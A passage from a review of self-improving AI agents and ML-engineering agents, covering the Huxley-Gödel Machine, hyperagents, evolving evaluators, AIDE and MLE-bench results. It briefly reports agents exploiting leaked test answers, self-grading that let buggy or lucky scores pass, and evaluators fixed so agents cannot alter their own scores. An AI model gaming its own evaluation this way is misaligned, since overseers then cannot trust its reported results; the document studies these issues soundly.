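| A's first child | 8 of 20 | 40% | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| A's second child | 5 of 20 | 25% | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| B | 9 of 20 | 45% | 33 of 60 | 55% |
| B's first child | 12 of 20 | 60% | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| B's second child | 12 of 20 | 60% | 12 of 20 | 60% |

A is the best agent in the tree, so a rule that always edits the highest scorer would edit A again, even though both earlier edits made it worse. By estimated CMP, B is a better parent than A, and B's children are better still. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule would probably also choose one of B's children, because they have no children yet. But it would be more than twice as likely to pick A as B, because it counts an agent's children and ignores how well they perform.

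The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to edit. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centred near the score of the agent's clade, then edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide if the clade has had few tests, which gives little-tested clades a chance of being chosen. The system also runs tests one task at a time and then chooses which agent to test next, so it need not spend 60 tests on an agent that fails the first nine. It adds new agents slowly as tests accumulate, and 800 tests allow about 55 agents.

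The clade estimate correlated much better with the best descendant's score, at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To avoid a circular comparison, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant. However, the figures for the three systems come from three different trees, and the estimate has the advantage of using other descendants' results, which a search doesn't have for a new agent. The measure helps a search choose where to look next, but a high clade score doesn't show that the ancestor was good at editing, because its descendants may simply have inherited good code.

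Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to the true CMP could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that each edit uses one unit of a fixed budget, and that the Gödel machine finds its proofs without using any of the budget. The result is a reason to guide the search by CMP, but it doesn't extend to a search that relies on the estimate.

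### Results and compute savings

To compare the three systems directly, Wang and colleagues started each from the same agent and allowed it up to 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 edited the agents and GPT-5 mini ran them, while two open-weight Qwen models filled those roles on Polyglot.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
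| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | stopped by errors | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The new system leads the Darwin Gödel Machine by just two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench. Its time savings are much clearer, with 2.4 times fewer CPU-hours on SWE-bench and almost seven times fewer on Polyglot. Much of these savings may have little to do with using clades to choose better parents, because the new system also starts another job as soon as a processor is free, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

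A longer run, which used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 8,000 tests, raised the score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark, none of which had appeared in the search, the agent scored 40.1% and its starting agent scored 34.8%. SWE-agent, a leading human-built harness, solved one task fewer than the new agent with the same model, scoring 39.6%. Wang and colleagues describe their result as human-level design, which is accurate for this test. With GPT-5, the agent scored 48.8%, while SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet scored 48.3%, but the models differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness.

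### Evidence from 2026

An independent repeat of the original experiment would be valuable because so much depends on a few expensive runs. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, promise "reproducible engineering evidence" but did not rerun the Darwin Gödel Machine. They analyse its published figures and check whether it meets four conditions for what they call recursive self-design. The conditions are that people can inspect and modify the system, an AI proposes the changes, test results influence which changes survive, and the survivors serve as starting points for later rounds. They find that it meets all four, and more fully than the Self-Taught Optimizer does. They also provide a small test protocol for others to run, but no completed run of their own.

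The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports that two agents in the archive had tried to add finer-grained file editing, and one scored 23.3% while the other scored 40.5%. Performance thus depends on the implementation as well as the idea, so a search that tries several implementations has an advantage over one that tries each idea once.

The comparison by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a replication. They reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with newer models, using its published code and advice from two of its creators, and it again improved its starting agent. The agent's score on SWE-bench rose 13 points from 40%, compared with 30 points from 20% in the original experiment. This confirms the basic result, though the different models and smaller number of tests make the two gains hard to compare.

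*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) goes further by removing the benchmark from the loop. It starts with an adapted version of the agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agent reads complete records of earlier self-edits, including failed commands and awkward workarounds, and uses them to decide what to fix in its own code. The edited agent then does the next round. Two lines of agents run side by side for ten generations and can read each other's latest records. One is told to add missing capabilities, and the other to get better at changing course when a plan fails. The agents can check that their code runs, but the method uses no task score to decide what to keep. This is hardly a search by the usual definition, because the model's judgement replaces both the evaluator and the selection rule.

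SelfSearch worked about as well as searches that used scores. Both SelfSearch agents solved 87.3% of 110 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 86.4% and 81.8% for the best agents from two searches that tested each new agent on ten other SWE-bench tasks. Those two searches cost $7.90 and $8.59, while the SelfSearch run with a DeepSeek model cost $4.03. On the command-line tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, the two final SelfSearch agents scored 73.0% and 71.9% with a DeepSeek model, compared with 65.2% for the starting agent. With a GPT model they scored 55.1% and 44.9%, compared with 43.8%. The two agents' average score improved on all three benchmarks with both models, although one DeepSeek agent got slightly worse on a multilingual coding benchmark.

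The early edits suggest why a score was unnecessary. In the first two generations, the GPT agents added a tool for replacing exact text and another for viewing selected lines, the same improvements to file editing that the Darwin Gödel Machine had found in 2025. A current model can probably add such tools without a score to guide it, once it is allowed to edit its own code. These easy gains would then run out, as they do with repeated sampling from a model, and further improvement would again require tests.

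Yang and colleagues also repeated the check with a fixed editor. When the starting agent made all the edits, the average score on 120 SWE-bench tasks was 2.9 points lower with DeepSeek and 1.7 points lower with GPT. The direction agrees with the earlier result, but 2.9 points is only three or four tasks per agent, and each figure comes from a single search. One GPT line also built a tool for reading the long records of earlier edits. The other line adopted it in the next generation, and both kept refining it. Neither final agent used it on any of the 269 benchmark tasks. It helped only with self-improvement, so selecting agents purely for their coding scores would not have directly favored keeping it.

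Yang and colleagues do not count the Darwin Gödel Machine or the Huxley-Gödel Machine as systems whose improver evolves, because a separate procedure proposes the changes. This seems too strict, since results in the Darwin Gödel Machine differed by about ten points depending on which agent carried out the proposals. But o1, which decided what to change, was no better at this in the last iteration than in the first.

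## Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed, hand-written step in which o1 decides what an agent should improve. It also relies on coding skill carrying over to self-editing, which doesn't work for tasks outside programming. For example, an agent that learned to write better poems would not become better at editing its own source code.

A second agent could improve the improver, but the second agent's design would also be fixed, and adding a third would only move the problem up a level. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, first published in March 2026 and revised in November) avoids this regress by putting the improver inside the program it edits.

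### One program with two editable parts

A hyperagent is a single Python program containing a task agent, which solves the tasks, and a meta agent, which can edit the task agent's code and its own. Zhang and colleagues started with a very simple version. Its task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the reply. Its meta agent has a shell, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The meta agent also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations left.

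The search keeps an archive, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and picks parents in much the same way. But here the parent's own meta agent decides what to change and writes a modified copy of the whole program.

The language model, the tasks, the evaluator and the number of iterations stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. This keeps the runs comparable and stops a hyperagent from altering its own score. It also means a hyperagent can change how it produces new versions, but not how the search scores them or selects which ones to build on.

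### Results in coding, paper review and robotics

On the Polyglot programming exercises, the median score of five runs rose from 14% to 34% on the 50-task sample, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The final scores are close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 38% and 30.7%, although the hyperagents had no instructions written for coding. Making the improver editable therefore did not improve coding results, but any loss was small.

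A second experiment ran for 100 iterations on two other tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns. The robot had to walk forward during the search, but in the held-out test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

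| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| The starting meta agent makes every edit | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, built for coding | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.63 | 0.348 |

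The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so the zero doesn't measure how well the model could judge papers. One evolved reviewer that accepted 99% of the papers was right 49% of the time, so guessing would score about 0.5. Judgement therefore improved from about 0.5 to 0.71 (confidence interval 0.59 to 0.75).

When the starting meta agent made every edit, the typical run did not produce a usable reviewer in 100 attempts. Keeping the editor fixed hurt results much more here than in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a fixed editor still achieved more than half of the gain. But the starting meta agent was also unusually bare. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, whose instruction step is also fixed but much more detailed, came fairly close to the hyperagents, with no statistically significant differences. This suggests that hyperagents did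 on their own the adaptation that people otherwise had to do by hand for each new domain.

### Moving a meta agent to a new domain

To measure directly whether the improver has become better, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k, for a meta agent M and a task agent A:

imp@k(M, A) = (score of the best agent that M makes from A in k steps) − (score of A)

M stays frozen, so the measure captures how well M can already improve agents. The researchers use validation tasks to select the best new agent and separate test tasks to calculate the scores. They set k to 50 and tested M on grading solutions to olympiad maths problems, a domain not used in the earlier runs. The agent labels each solution as incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct, and its score is the fraction of labels that match those of human experts.

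From each of the five earlier runs they took one hyperagent to transfer. They did not simply take the top scorer, but the agent with the highest growth score

G(i) = average over descendants j of (αⱼ − αᵢ) · 0.6^d

where α is an agent's score and d is the number of edits between i and j. A direct child that scores ten points more than its parent contributes six points to this average, and an equally good descendant three edits away contributes only about two. The formula favours agents whose own edits soon lead to something better.

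Finally, they split each hyperagent into its task agent and meta agent, and transferred either one, both or neither. They replaced whatever they did not transfer with the starting version.

| Transferred part | imp@50 in the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.62 |
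| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The row for the meta agent alone is the evidence of second-order improvement. The old and new improvers started with the same task agent and had the same number of steps, but the new ones produced far better agents for a task that neither had worked on. Agents transferred from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had an imp@50 of zero. (Srikanth and colleagues use "second-order generalization" differently, to mean that a rewritten agent still does well on benchmarks outside the search.) The budget counts steps rather than compute, which weakens the comparison because an evolved meta agent may make more model calls in each step.

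The size of the improvement is hard to judge. Here too the starting task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so a single formatting fix could have raised the score a great deal. Much of the 0.62 may therefore come from evolved meta agents detecting a fault that the starting meta agent kept missing. A hand-made grader called ProofAutoGrader scores 0.67 on the same test.

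The code they wrote for themselves fits this explanation. The starting meta agent was given the location of the test results but no instruction to read them. Evolved versions added a function that summarises recent results and puts the summary into the meta agent's own prompt. They also kept a file of scores from each generation and a memory of what had worked. In one run, the memory recorded that generation 55 was too harsh on papers, and that the changes made in generation 65 had overcorrected, so that generation 66 accepted 94% of them. Other versions planned around the number of iterations left, making large changes early and fixing bugs late. These habits are useful in any domain, which explains why they transfer. They are also fairly elementary, and an improvement such as starting to read test results can be made only once.

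### Whether the gains build up

If such gains compound, a hyperagent with a head start should reach a higher final score as well as save time. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the full search on maths grading for 200 iterations, with the meta agent editable again. Runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.61, but the difference was not statistically significant. The transferred hyperagents had already reached 0.63 in 50 iterations with their meta agents frozen, so the longer search added almost nothing. The head start saved time, but there is little sign that it raised the final score.

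When the search started with a strong task agent, ProofAutoGrader, and a transferred meta agent, it still raised the test score from 0.67 to 0.70 and accuracy on the whole benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. Progress generally levelled off within a few hundred iterations. The researchers suggest that the fixed tasks and tests may be responsible, and write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

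Outside tests raise the question of how often hyperagents edit the improver. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran hyperagents on six games and classified every change that survived to the end. None of these changes modified the improver, yet performance on new instances at the training difficulty rose in five of the six games. A hyperagent can therefore improve a good deal at a task without any second-order improvement.

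Xu and colleagues then applied the method to an existing harness and explicitly allowed the improver to evolve. This time, between 20% and 46% of the surviving changes were to the improver. On a combat game, the original harness scored 0.751, the version with a fixed improver 1.207 and the version with an editable one 1.326, so about four-fifths of the gain came without any change to the improver. This is only one game, and the paper reports no repeat runs. The ordinary hyperagent, which had not changed its improver, scored highest, at 1.433.

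*RSIFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat larger effect. In its system, a meta agent chooses whether to retrain the model, edit the harness or revise the answers, and collects lessons from each attempt. Preventing the meta agent from evolving lowered the average score by 5.7 points over five rounds. Scores fell by more than ten points on coding, about four on tool use and about three on search questions. The system also beat hyperagents on all the benchmarks, but hyperagents cannot retrain the model, and five rounds give them little time to develop a better improver.

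### A robot agent that rewrites its improvement method

Hyperagents started with almost no improvement method, whereas Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, started with one they had already revised twice by hand. They asked whether their system could improve it further. They used a scale from *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), whose upper levels are only for systems that change their own improvement method and show that the change leads to better robots.

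In the inner part of the system, a language model controls a simulated robot arm and can make up to 14 model requests per task. A second model call, the proposer, reads the failed attempts and rewrites the rules and facts in the agent's prompt. The system keeps the new text only if the agent then succeeds in at least three more validation attempts than before and is no less safe. On kinds of tasks not used in the search, the starting agent succeeded in 42 of 99 attempts, while the agents from five runs of the two later versions of the method succeeded in 60 to 84.

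Most of the gain came from putting more arm movements into each model request, not from learning about the robot. The gain was also specific to the model. When a different model used one of the learned prompts, its successes fell from 21 to 13.

An outer loop rewrites the method text, which tells the proposer how to analyse failures and write rules. Each new method gets two fresh inner runs, and replaces the old one if the resulting agents do clearly better. The first three rewrites failed. They had filled up with operating instructions for this particular robot, such as how high to hover, which belong in the agent's rules and not in the method for writing them. Yang and Xu then barred the method from naming the robot's parts, tools or movements. One of the next three rewrites passed, with 112 successes in 144 attempts against 83 for the original method. But the original method, with almost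 the same wording, had scored 117 in the first trial, so the 83 was probably bad luck.

They therefore ran each method three more times from the beginning. On one of the two held-out sets, the original method's agents scored 42, 82 and 42 out of 99, and the new method's agents scored 79, 84 and 66. Both scores of 42 are those of the unchanged starting agent, because those runs found no acceptable edit. The new method thus seems more reliable, though its best score was only slightly higher.

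Even this is uncertain. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and in three of them the group assigned to the new method has a total at least as high as the one observed. The probability of such a result by chance is therefore 3/20, or 0.15. On the other held-out set it was 0.10. The lowest possible probability with three runs per method was 0.05, so there were too few runs to settle the question.

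The new method also failed a safety criterion that Yang and Xu had set in advance. Its agents touched the table in two held-out attempts, while the original method's agents touched it in none. Part of one finger sits 12 mm below the point that the robot's tools report, so the agent could not tell how close it was to the table. Agents that use the arm more run into such hidden hazards more often.

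Together with the transfer test, this suggests that it is easy to show that an improver has become better at improving when the first version is very poor, and much harder when people have already worked on that version.

### Opening up the outer loop

If fixed parts cause the search to level off, the obvious remedy is to let them change too. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the rule for choosing parents. Hyperagents that started with random choice and could rewrite the rule averaged 0.491 across the paper review and robot reward tasks. The average was 0.428 with random choice throughout and 0.532 with the hand-made rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In every run, the agents reinvented a well-known type of rule that gives a bonus to options the search has rarely tried.

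Better hand-designed components also still help. *MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave the meta agents a shared record of which changes had raised or lowered scores anywhere in the archive. The median score on paper review rose from 0.71 to 0.79, and across all the tasks the system found its best agent in 1.7 to 2.9 times fewer iterations. *MetaShare* also had several meta agents propose edits in parallel, which may account for part of the gain.

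The evaluator is more delicate to change. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student at Cambridge, says in *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a July 2026 University of Cambridge article, that an agent can "only get as good as the test that scores it". Some tasks, such as writing a paper, may have no automatic test.

In Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, the evaluators are agents too, and the search improves them alongside the agents that they grade. It runs in stages called epochs:

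1. During an epoch, one evaluator grades all the agents and does not change, so their scores are comparable.
2. Meanwhile the search develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with trusted labels, such as proofs that human experts have graded.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over if it does better on these examples than the current evaluator.
4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, and grades old agents again only when it needs them.

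A replacement can still be a mistake if the measurements are noisy. Let Q be an evaluator's true accuracy on the trusted examples, and suppose that every estimate of Q is off by at most η. Then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

In the worst case, the estimate for the new evaluator is η too high and the estimate for the old one is η too low. If estimates are accurate to within three points, a replacement can therefore be at most six points worse than the evaluator it replaces.

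Iacob and colleagues compared this with a hyperagent search that uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade estimate and keeps its evaluators fixed. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, which has ordinary tests, they added an evolving code reviewer as a second source of feedback. Their best agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, against 75.0% for the fixed-evaluator search, which stopped finding better agents sooner. These percentages fit a test set of 28 tasks, or a multiple of 28, so the lead could be as small as two tasks. On Polyglot, the lead was smaller, at 71.7% to 69.9%.

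The difference was larger in paper writing, where no benchmark exists. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from the evolving system and 21.8% of those from the fixed one, which used about the same resources for search. One reviewer came from the evolving system itself, but the other three also accepted more of that system's papers. No human reviewed the papers, so we know that the evolving system got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but not whether it wrote better papers.

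The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To counter this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers accepted by a reviewer that had since been replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates but was somewhat less accurate. People still had to notice the bias and decide what to reward.

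The advantage is smaller in proof writing. At the longest search, the best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system. Without the evolved grader on the panel, the prover averaged 4.03 and the hand-built system 4.08.

This method only partly meets Schmid's condition that a system should raise the standard of its own test without being able to cheat on it, because the agents cannot add to the fixed set of trusted examples. Once two evaluators agree with the human labels equally well, the labels cannot be used to choose between them, and people must supply new labels or another objective for further progress.

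## AIDE and MLE-bench: agents that do machine-learning engineering

Most of the searches described so far changed an agent's harness but not its language model. Improving the model takes machine-learning work, which mostly means writing training code, running it and keeping the changes that help. Agents that do this work well could eventually improve the models they run on. Researchers test agents on a small version of this work using past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction model for a given dataset.

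### A tree of scripts

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat machine-learning engineering as a search over Python scripts. Each script trains a model, and a function h scores it, for example by the model's accuracy on data kept out of training. The aim is to find

s* = argmax h(s)

which is the script s with the highest score. The score depends only on the script, so the agent can go back to any earlier script and continue from there.

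AIDE (AI-Driven Exploration) stores every script as a node in a tree. A fixed rule chooses between three actions:

- Draft: until there are enough first attempts, the language model plans and writes a new script from scratch.
- Debug: if a script has crashed and has repair attempts left, the model reads the error and tries to fix it.
- Improve: otherwise, the model makes a single change to the best script so far, which makes it possible to measure what that change did.

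The prompt contains a summary of earlier attempts and their scores, along with basic facts about the data such as the column names.

Suppose the task is to predict which customers will cancel a subscription, and AIDE writes three drafts before improving any of them. The scores in this example are invented.

| Node | Action | Change | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft | Simple statistical model | 0.78 |
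| 2 | Draft | Decision trees | Crashes on a misspelt column name |
| 3 | Draft | Small neural network | 0.80 |
| 4 | Debug node 2 | Corrects the column name | 0.83 |
| 5 | Improve node 4 | Adds the days since each customer's last login | 0.85 |
| 6 | Improve node 5 | Makes the trees deeper | 0.84 |

Node 6 is worse than its parent, so AIDE returns to node 5 and tries something else. If time runs out, it submits node 5. This rule is greedy, meaning AIDE always tries to improve the best script it has. It will never return to the neural network, even if two more changes would have brought that script's score to 0.90.

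In an early test on 16 Kaggle tasks, AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo beat 51% of the human entrants on average. A conventional tool that searches a fixed set of models and settings beat 35%, and a person using ChatGPT with the same model as AIDE beat 41%. The comparison is biased in AIDE's favour, because the person stopped at the first valid submission and the conventional tool had only ten minutes to search.

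AIDE improves the scripts it writes for a competition, but it starts the next one with the same harness and model. Srikanth and colleagues later had another agent rewrite a research agent of this kind.

### MLE-bench and its first results

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) consists of 75 Kaggle competitions involving images, text, audio, tables and other data. An agent receives the task description and the data, and normally has 24 hours and one GPU to produce its predictions. Kaggle does not release the hidden test data for every competition, so the researchers split the public training data into new training and test sets. They work out where the agent's test score would have placed it on the human leaderboard.

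The main measure is the share of attempts that win a medal. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% in competitions with at least 1,000 teams, the top 100 in those with 250 to 999 teams, and the top 40% in smaller ones. *MLE-bench* awards medals in all 75 competitions, whereas Kaggle awards none in some types. For this reason, *When Agents Train Algorithms*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, warns against comparing an agent's medal rate with a person's.

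The best result in 2024 was 16.9%, from AIDE running OpenAI's o1-preview. The harness made a large difference at that time. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with the general-purpose harness OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. On MLE-bench Lite, the 22 least complex competitions, o1-preview scored 7.6% without AIDE and 36.4% with it.

### The standings in 2026

Scores have more than quadrupled since then. In April 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* scored 77.8%, but that agent used test answers that leak from some of the data files. In one competition, about predicting which online requests for a free pizza succeed, a data field reveals the outcome. The best entries without declared leaks scored 61.3%. OpenAI lists four competitions with leaks, together worth up to five percentage points, and has postponed fixing them until a second version of the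 benchmark.

Several later papers report higher scores on the full set. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes a specialised harness for long research tasks. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses what makes a task hard before it writes a solution. In *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two agents take turns working on the same files.

| System | Time per competition | Medal rate |
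|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview (2024) | 24 hours | 16.9% |
| Best leaderboard entries without declared leaks (early 2026) | 12 or 24 hours | 61.3% |
| *ScienceFlow* (August 2026) | 24 hours | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, from Li and colleagues (October 2026) | 6 hours | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol taking turns, from Li and colleagues | 6 hours | 78.2% |
| Pro² Agent, from Chen and colleagues (November 2026) | 24 hours | 70.7% |
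| Pro² Agent with more time | 48 hours | 76.0% |

Chen and colleagues report 76.0% from a single run and call it the highest rate reported on the full benchmark, but the 78.2%, an average of three runs, appeared a month earlier. Current models would probably do better. Li and colleagues had access to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra but used them only for a separate programming problem.

In the two-agent system, each agent runs up to five experiments and then hands over to the other, which inherits all the code and results but starts with an empty context. Much of the benefit comes from this fresh start, since Claude Opus 5 scored 76.0% in a single run when it took over from itself. The second model helped most on the 15 most complex competitions, where the pair won medals in 62.2% of attempts, compared with 46.7% for either model alone and for Opus taking over from itself.

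Specialised harnesses now help much less than AIDE did in 2024, and sometimes lower scores. On 16 of the competitions, an older DeepSeek model scored 16.7% in DeepSeek's own general-purpose harness and 25.0% in ScienceFlow, a specialised one. A newer DeepSeek model scored 77.1% in the general-purpose harness and 68.8% in ScienceFlow, even though ScienceFlow had four times as much time. Two other specialised harnesses scored lower still.

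The results in *MLExpert* (2026) are more mixed. On MLE-bench Lite, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.3% in a specialised harness and 72.7% in OpenAI's general one, while GLM-5.3 scored 72.7% in the specialised harness and 77.3% in Claude Code. Each difference is one competition out of 22. These harnesses were built by hand, but a gain that an automated search finds with one model may also disappear with the next, as most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on Polyglot did.

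Medal rates are also a noisy measure. In the 17 competitions that *MLE-World* (2026) used, one competition produced 17 of the 31 gold medals, and nine produced no medals. AIDE won gold twice as often as another agent that ranked about ten percentile points higher on average. An agent's average position on the human leaderboard is more informative, because it also reflects improvements that earn no medal, such as a rise from the 5th to the 55th percentile.

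### Search policy and operators

An agent like AIDE has a search policy, which picks the script to work on next, and a set of operators, the prompted model calls that draft, debug and improve scripts. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately on MLE-bench Lite to find out which one limits the results.

They first kept AIDE's operators and replaced its greedy policy. One alternative was Monte Carlo tree search, which also gives some time to scripts that look worse. Starting at the root of the tree, it repeatedly moves from a node u to the child v with the highest value of

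Q(v) + c · √( ln N(u) / N(v) )

where Q(v) is the average score found in that branch, N counts visits and c sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches. In the invented example, suppose the search has visited the decision-tree branch three times, with an average score of 0.84, and each of the other two drafts once. With c = 0.25, the decision trees get 0.84 + 0.18 = 1.02 and the neural network gets 0.80 + 0.32 = 1.12. The search therefore returns to the neural network, which the greedy rule had abandoned. (The real system rescales the scores first.)

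With AIDE's operators, neither this method nor an evolutionary search did better than the greedy policy. Removing the summary of earlier attempts made almost no difference.

Toledo and colleagues then rewrote the operators to prompt the model for simple solutions first and more elaborate ones later. When the model improves a script, its prompt includes only earlier attempts to improve that script, which encourages variety. When it debugs, its prompt includes the whole history of attempted repairs, so that it doesn't keep undoing and redoing the same fix. With DeepSeek R1 and the greedy policy, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Switching to Monte Carlo tree search raised it to about 47%. The operators were therefore the main limit, and a better search policy helped only a little once they had improved.

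The surrounding software and hardware mattered at least as much. AIDE with o1-preview scored 35.2% in OpenAI's tests and 45.9% when Toledo and colleagues ran it in their own environment. They attribute the gain to the environment, but they also used a much more powerful GPU than the benchmark recommends.

In a later system from the same group, however, long searches largely made up for weak operators. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) ran eight agents in parallel on 30 of the competitions and measured their average percentile on the human leaderboards. Replacing each operator with a full agent that can run code and inspect the results before it submits a script raised the average by 5.5 points after three hours, but by only 2.3 after 72.

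Building on earlier solutions mattered more. After 72 hours, the eight agents reached a percentile rank of 76.0 when they could develop one another's scripts, and 65.2 when each kept starting from scratch. El and colleagues found no such benefit when they searched for agent designs, but their search might have been too short to show it, because the independent agents in *AIRA2* improved quickly for a few hours before levelling off. Upgrading the model from Gemini 3.0 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro helped about as much as sharing scripts, raising the 24-hour result from 71.8 to 81.5.

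### Choosing the final answer

When the search ends, the agent submits the script with the best validation score, measured on part of its training data. Toledo and colleagues found that choosing the final script by its hidden test score instead would raise the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. For the agents that used Monte Carlo tree search or evolution, this final choice accounted for the whole gap in medal rate between a normal search and one guided by test scores throughout.

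Choosing the best of many scripts by test score partly rewards luck, so a better selection method could recover at most the 9 to 13 points. Submitting the three scripts with the best validation scores and counting only the best result added about ten points, but the same luck inflates this figure.

During AIDE's 24-hour runs, validation scores kept rising while test results levelled off. Toledo and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, in which the scripts became too closely fitted to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found a simpler cause, which was that the agents graded their own scripts and could divide the data differently each time. A lucky division could make a poor script look good. Sometimes a bug in the grading code produced a perfect score, and the search then built on a worthless script.

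To remove this noise, they set aside the same tenth of the training data for every script, hid the answers from the agents and graded the scripts outside the agents' reach. With this fixed test, the average percentile rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72, whereas without it the average stayed at about 56. The researchers also reserved another tenth of the data, which the search never used. Using it to choose the final script made hardly any difference, which suggests that the agents had not yet overfitted to the first set. At 72 hours, a reliable evaluator thus helped more than stronger operators or shared solutions.

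### Comparisons with human experts

Li and colleagues' system, in which two agents alternate, beat the median human entrant in 90.7% of the competitions. But some of those competitions date from 2013, and an agent can often download pretrained models that the human entrants did not have.

RE-Bench, published in 2024 by the evaluation organisation METR, avoids this problem by giving the same seven AI research tasks to agents and human experts. The tasks include speeding up a GPU kernel and training the small language model GPT-2 to answer questions. According to Jiang and colleagues, AIDE with o1-preview outperformed the experts on average within the first six hours because it could try many more solutions. With more time, the experts caught up. On the kernel task, however, AIDE's solution beat those of all nine experts, who had up to 64 hours.

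AIDE did worse when a task involved a large codebase or when one improvement required several steps. When asked to build an agent that solves programming problems in Rust, it kept patching the same approach. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the greedy policy gets stuck this way on hard research tasks. The results come from a 2024 model, so they are a poor guide to how long an expert would now need to overtake an agent.

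Results in newer comparisons vary widely by field. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, the system of Hambardzumyan and colleagues beat the best published human result on six. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia (2026) tested AIDE and two other agents on medical imaging challenges, where agents must handle everything from preparing the scans to training the model. Running on versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, the agents mostly ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts. They lacked both medical knowledge and the engineering skill to process such data. The tests date from late 2025, so newer models may do better.

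### From competitions to research code

An AIDE solution is a single script, while a research project usually starts from a repository that has many files and implements someone else's method. The eight tasks in *FML-bench* (2025) use academic repositories of this kind. Agents that explored many different ideas did best on them, which would be evidence against AIDE's approach of refining one script. But search strategy may not explain the result, because the agents also differed in other ways. One was Claude Code, while the other two ran on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

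The new version, *FML-bench* (2026), has 18 tasks from ten areas of machine learning and separates each agent's strategy from the software that runs its experiments. A simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search, and both did much better than the other four agents. Better results correlated with settling on a direction early, but not with the variety of solutions or the amount of compute used.

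Greedy search tended to work well on tasks where many changes help, and broader search on tasks where few do. An agent that started greedy and searched more broadly when its results stopped improving beat all six others. AIDE's basic method therefore seems to work on research code as well as in competitions. This does not show that an agent with many Kaggle medals will also be good at research, and the medical imaging results suggest that competition skill does not carry over to every field.

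### Choosing the question

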